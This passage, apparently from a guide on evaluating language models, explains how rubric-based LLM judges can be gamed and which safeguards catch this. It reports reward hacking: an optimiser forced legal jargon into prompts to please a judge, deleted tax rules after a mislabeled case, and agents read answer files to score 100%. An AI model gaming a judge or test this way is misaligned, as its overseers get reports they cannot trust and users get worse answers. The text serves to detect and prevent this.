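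The researchers blame adding up points, because a response can make up for a missed emergency with several easy extras. They tried grouping related criteria so that a response earned nothing from a group unless it met all of them, and gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that would cancel its points. This raised the consensus score to 36.8 and the ordinary score to 35.0, but the untrained model was still much better on the consensus criteria. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% made almost no difference.

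This result is a reason for caution about Health-SCORE. Its main test used HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, and scores on the same kind of criteria rose here while the consensus score collapsed. Health-SCORE penalises long-winded answers and produced shorter ones, so it may have avoided this problem, but its main test can't rule the problem out.

Changing only the prompt carries the same risk. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, ran systems for reviewing contracts and code in which one LLM repeatedly rewrote a prompt to get better ratings from a second LLM, the judge. The judge favoured explanations containing certain legal terms, so one optimiser rewrote the prompt to require them every time. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the assistant got no better at finding faults.

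In another case, a data error had labelled a contract as compliant when it lacked required tax clauses. The assistant correctly reported the omission, the judge marked the report wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The same could happen to the shop if one stored test wrongly listed 30 days for a December purchase. An optimiser might then raise the score by removing the holiday rule.

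### Safeguards before and after a release

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels never used in training | Gains that exist only on familiar cases | Good labels that can't improve the model |
| A different judge for evaluation | Exploitation of the training judge's errors | A second judge to run and calibrate |
| Deterministic checks | Violations of fixed rules | Code to maintain, and no help with tone |
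| Blind human comparison | Faults that judges share or the rubric omits | Raters' time and a slower release |
| Staged rollout | Problems with real users | A delay, and harm to the first group |
| Rollback | Nothing, but it limits the damage | Keeping the old version ready to run |

**Held-out labels** stop being independent if the shop keeps using them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are all right 80% of the time, and the shop tests each on 200 different replies. The best of them will score about 85% by luck. Testing every version on the same replies reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, so the shop should keep a final set that it uses only after it has chosen a version. People who write prompts shouldn't read the failures in that set either. Wahi gave the optimiser only training cases and used only the pass rate from the held-out cases. On the largest set, the pass rate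 rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests a real gain. Some other sets had only four to eight held-out cases, too few to reveal anything but a severe drop.

**A second judge** is most useful during training, because it can show when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random during training so that the model can't rely on a fixed list. Every 20 steps, the researchers also grade fresh answers with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap between the two judges' scores is a sign of hacking. But two judges with the same faulty rubric may agree that a worse model is better, as the panel did in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The shop should also ask for some verdicts without the rubric, and fix the rubric's gaps before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes a way to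 automate those repairs.

**Deterministic checks** should be able to overrule the LLM judge. In Wahi's system, a change that fails a deterministic check is rejected even if an LLM approves it. Across about 50 rounds of changes, these checks and automatic reversals stopped 13 changes, including one that would have cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. In the shop, a wrong deadline could set the whole reward to zero, however polite the reply.

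Wahi also recommends adding a test that no honest system can pass. Agents in an early version had found files containing the expected answers and scored 100% on a set of 47 cases. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. They were exposed because they had also "passed" a faulty case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation.

In a **blind comparison**, raters see replies from the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which is which. The shop would need over 1,000 labels to detect a five-point improvement, even with a judge's help. A smaller session where experienced staff use the new version for an afternoon can't measure a difference that small, but it can reveal a fault that nobody wrote a criterion for. OpenAI's experience suggests that even a vague complaint from such a session deserves investigation before release.

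A **staged rollout** gives the new version to a few users at first. If 5% of the shop's customers get it, it will write 500 of the next 10,000 replies. A fault that affects one reply in 100 will almost certainly appear in those 500, but one that affects one in 1,000 has only a 39% chance. Staff also have to notice the fault, so they should read a sample of the new replies rather than wait for complaints.

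**Rollback** works only if the shop has kept the old model, prompt, tools and policy files together, since an old prompt may not work with a new tool. It also doesn't undo what the assistant has already told people. The shop can honour the wrong deadlines it has promised, but the hospital would have to trace every patient whose clinician saw the faulty advice. Before releasing anything, the hospital therefore needs a way to record which version produced each answer.
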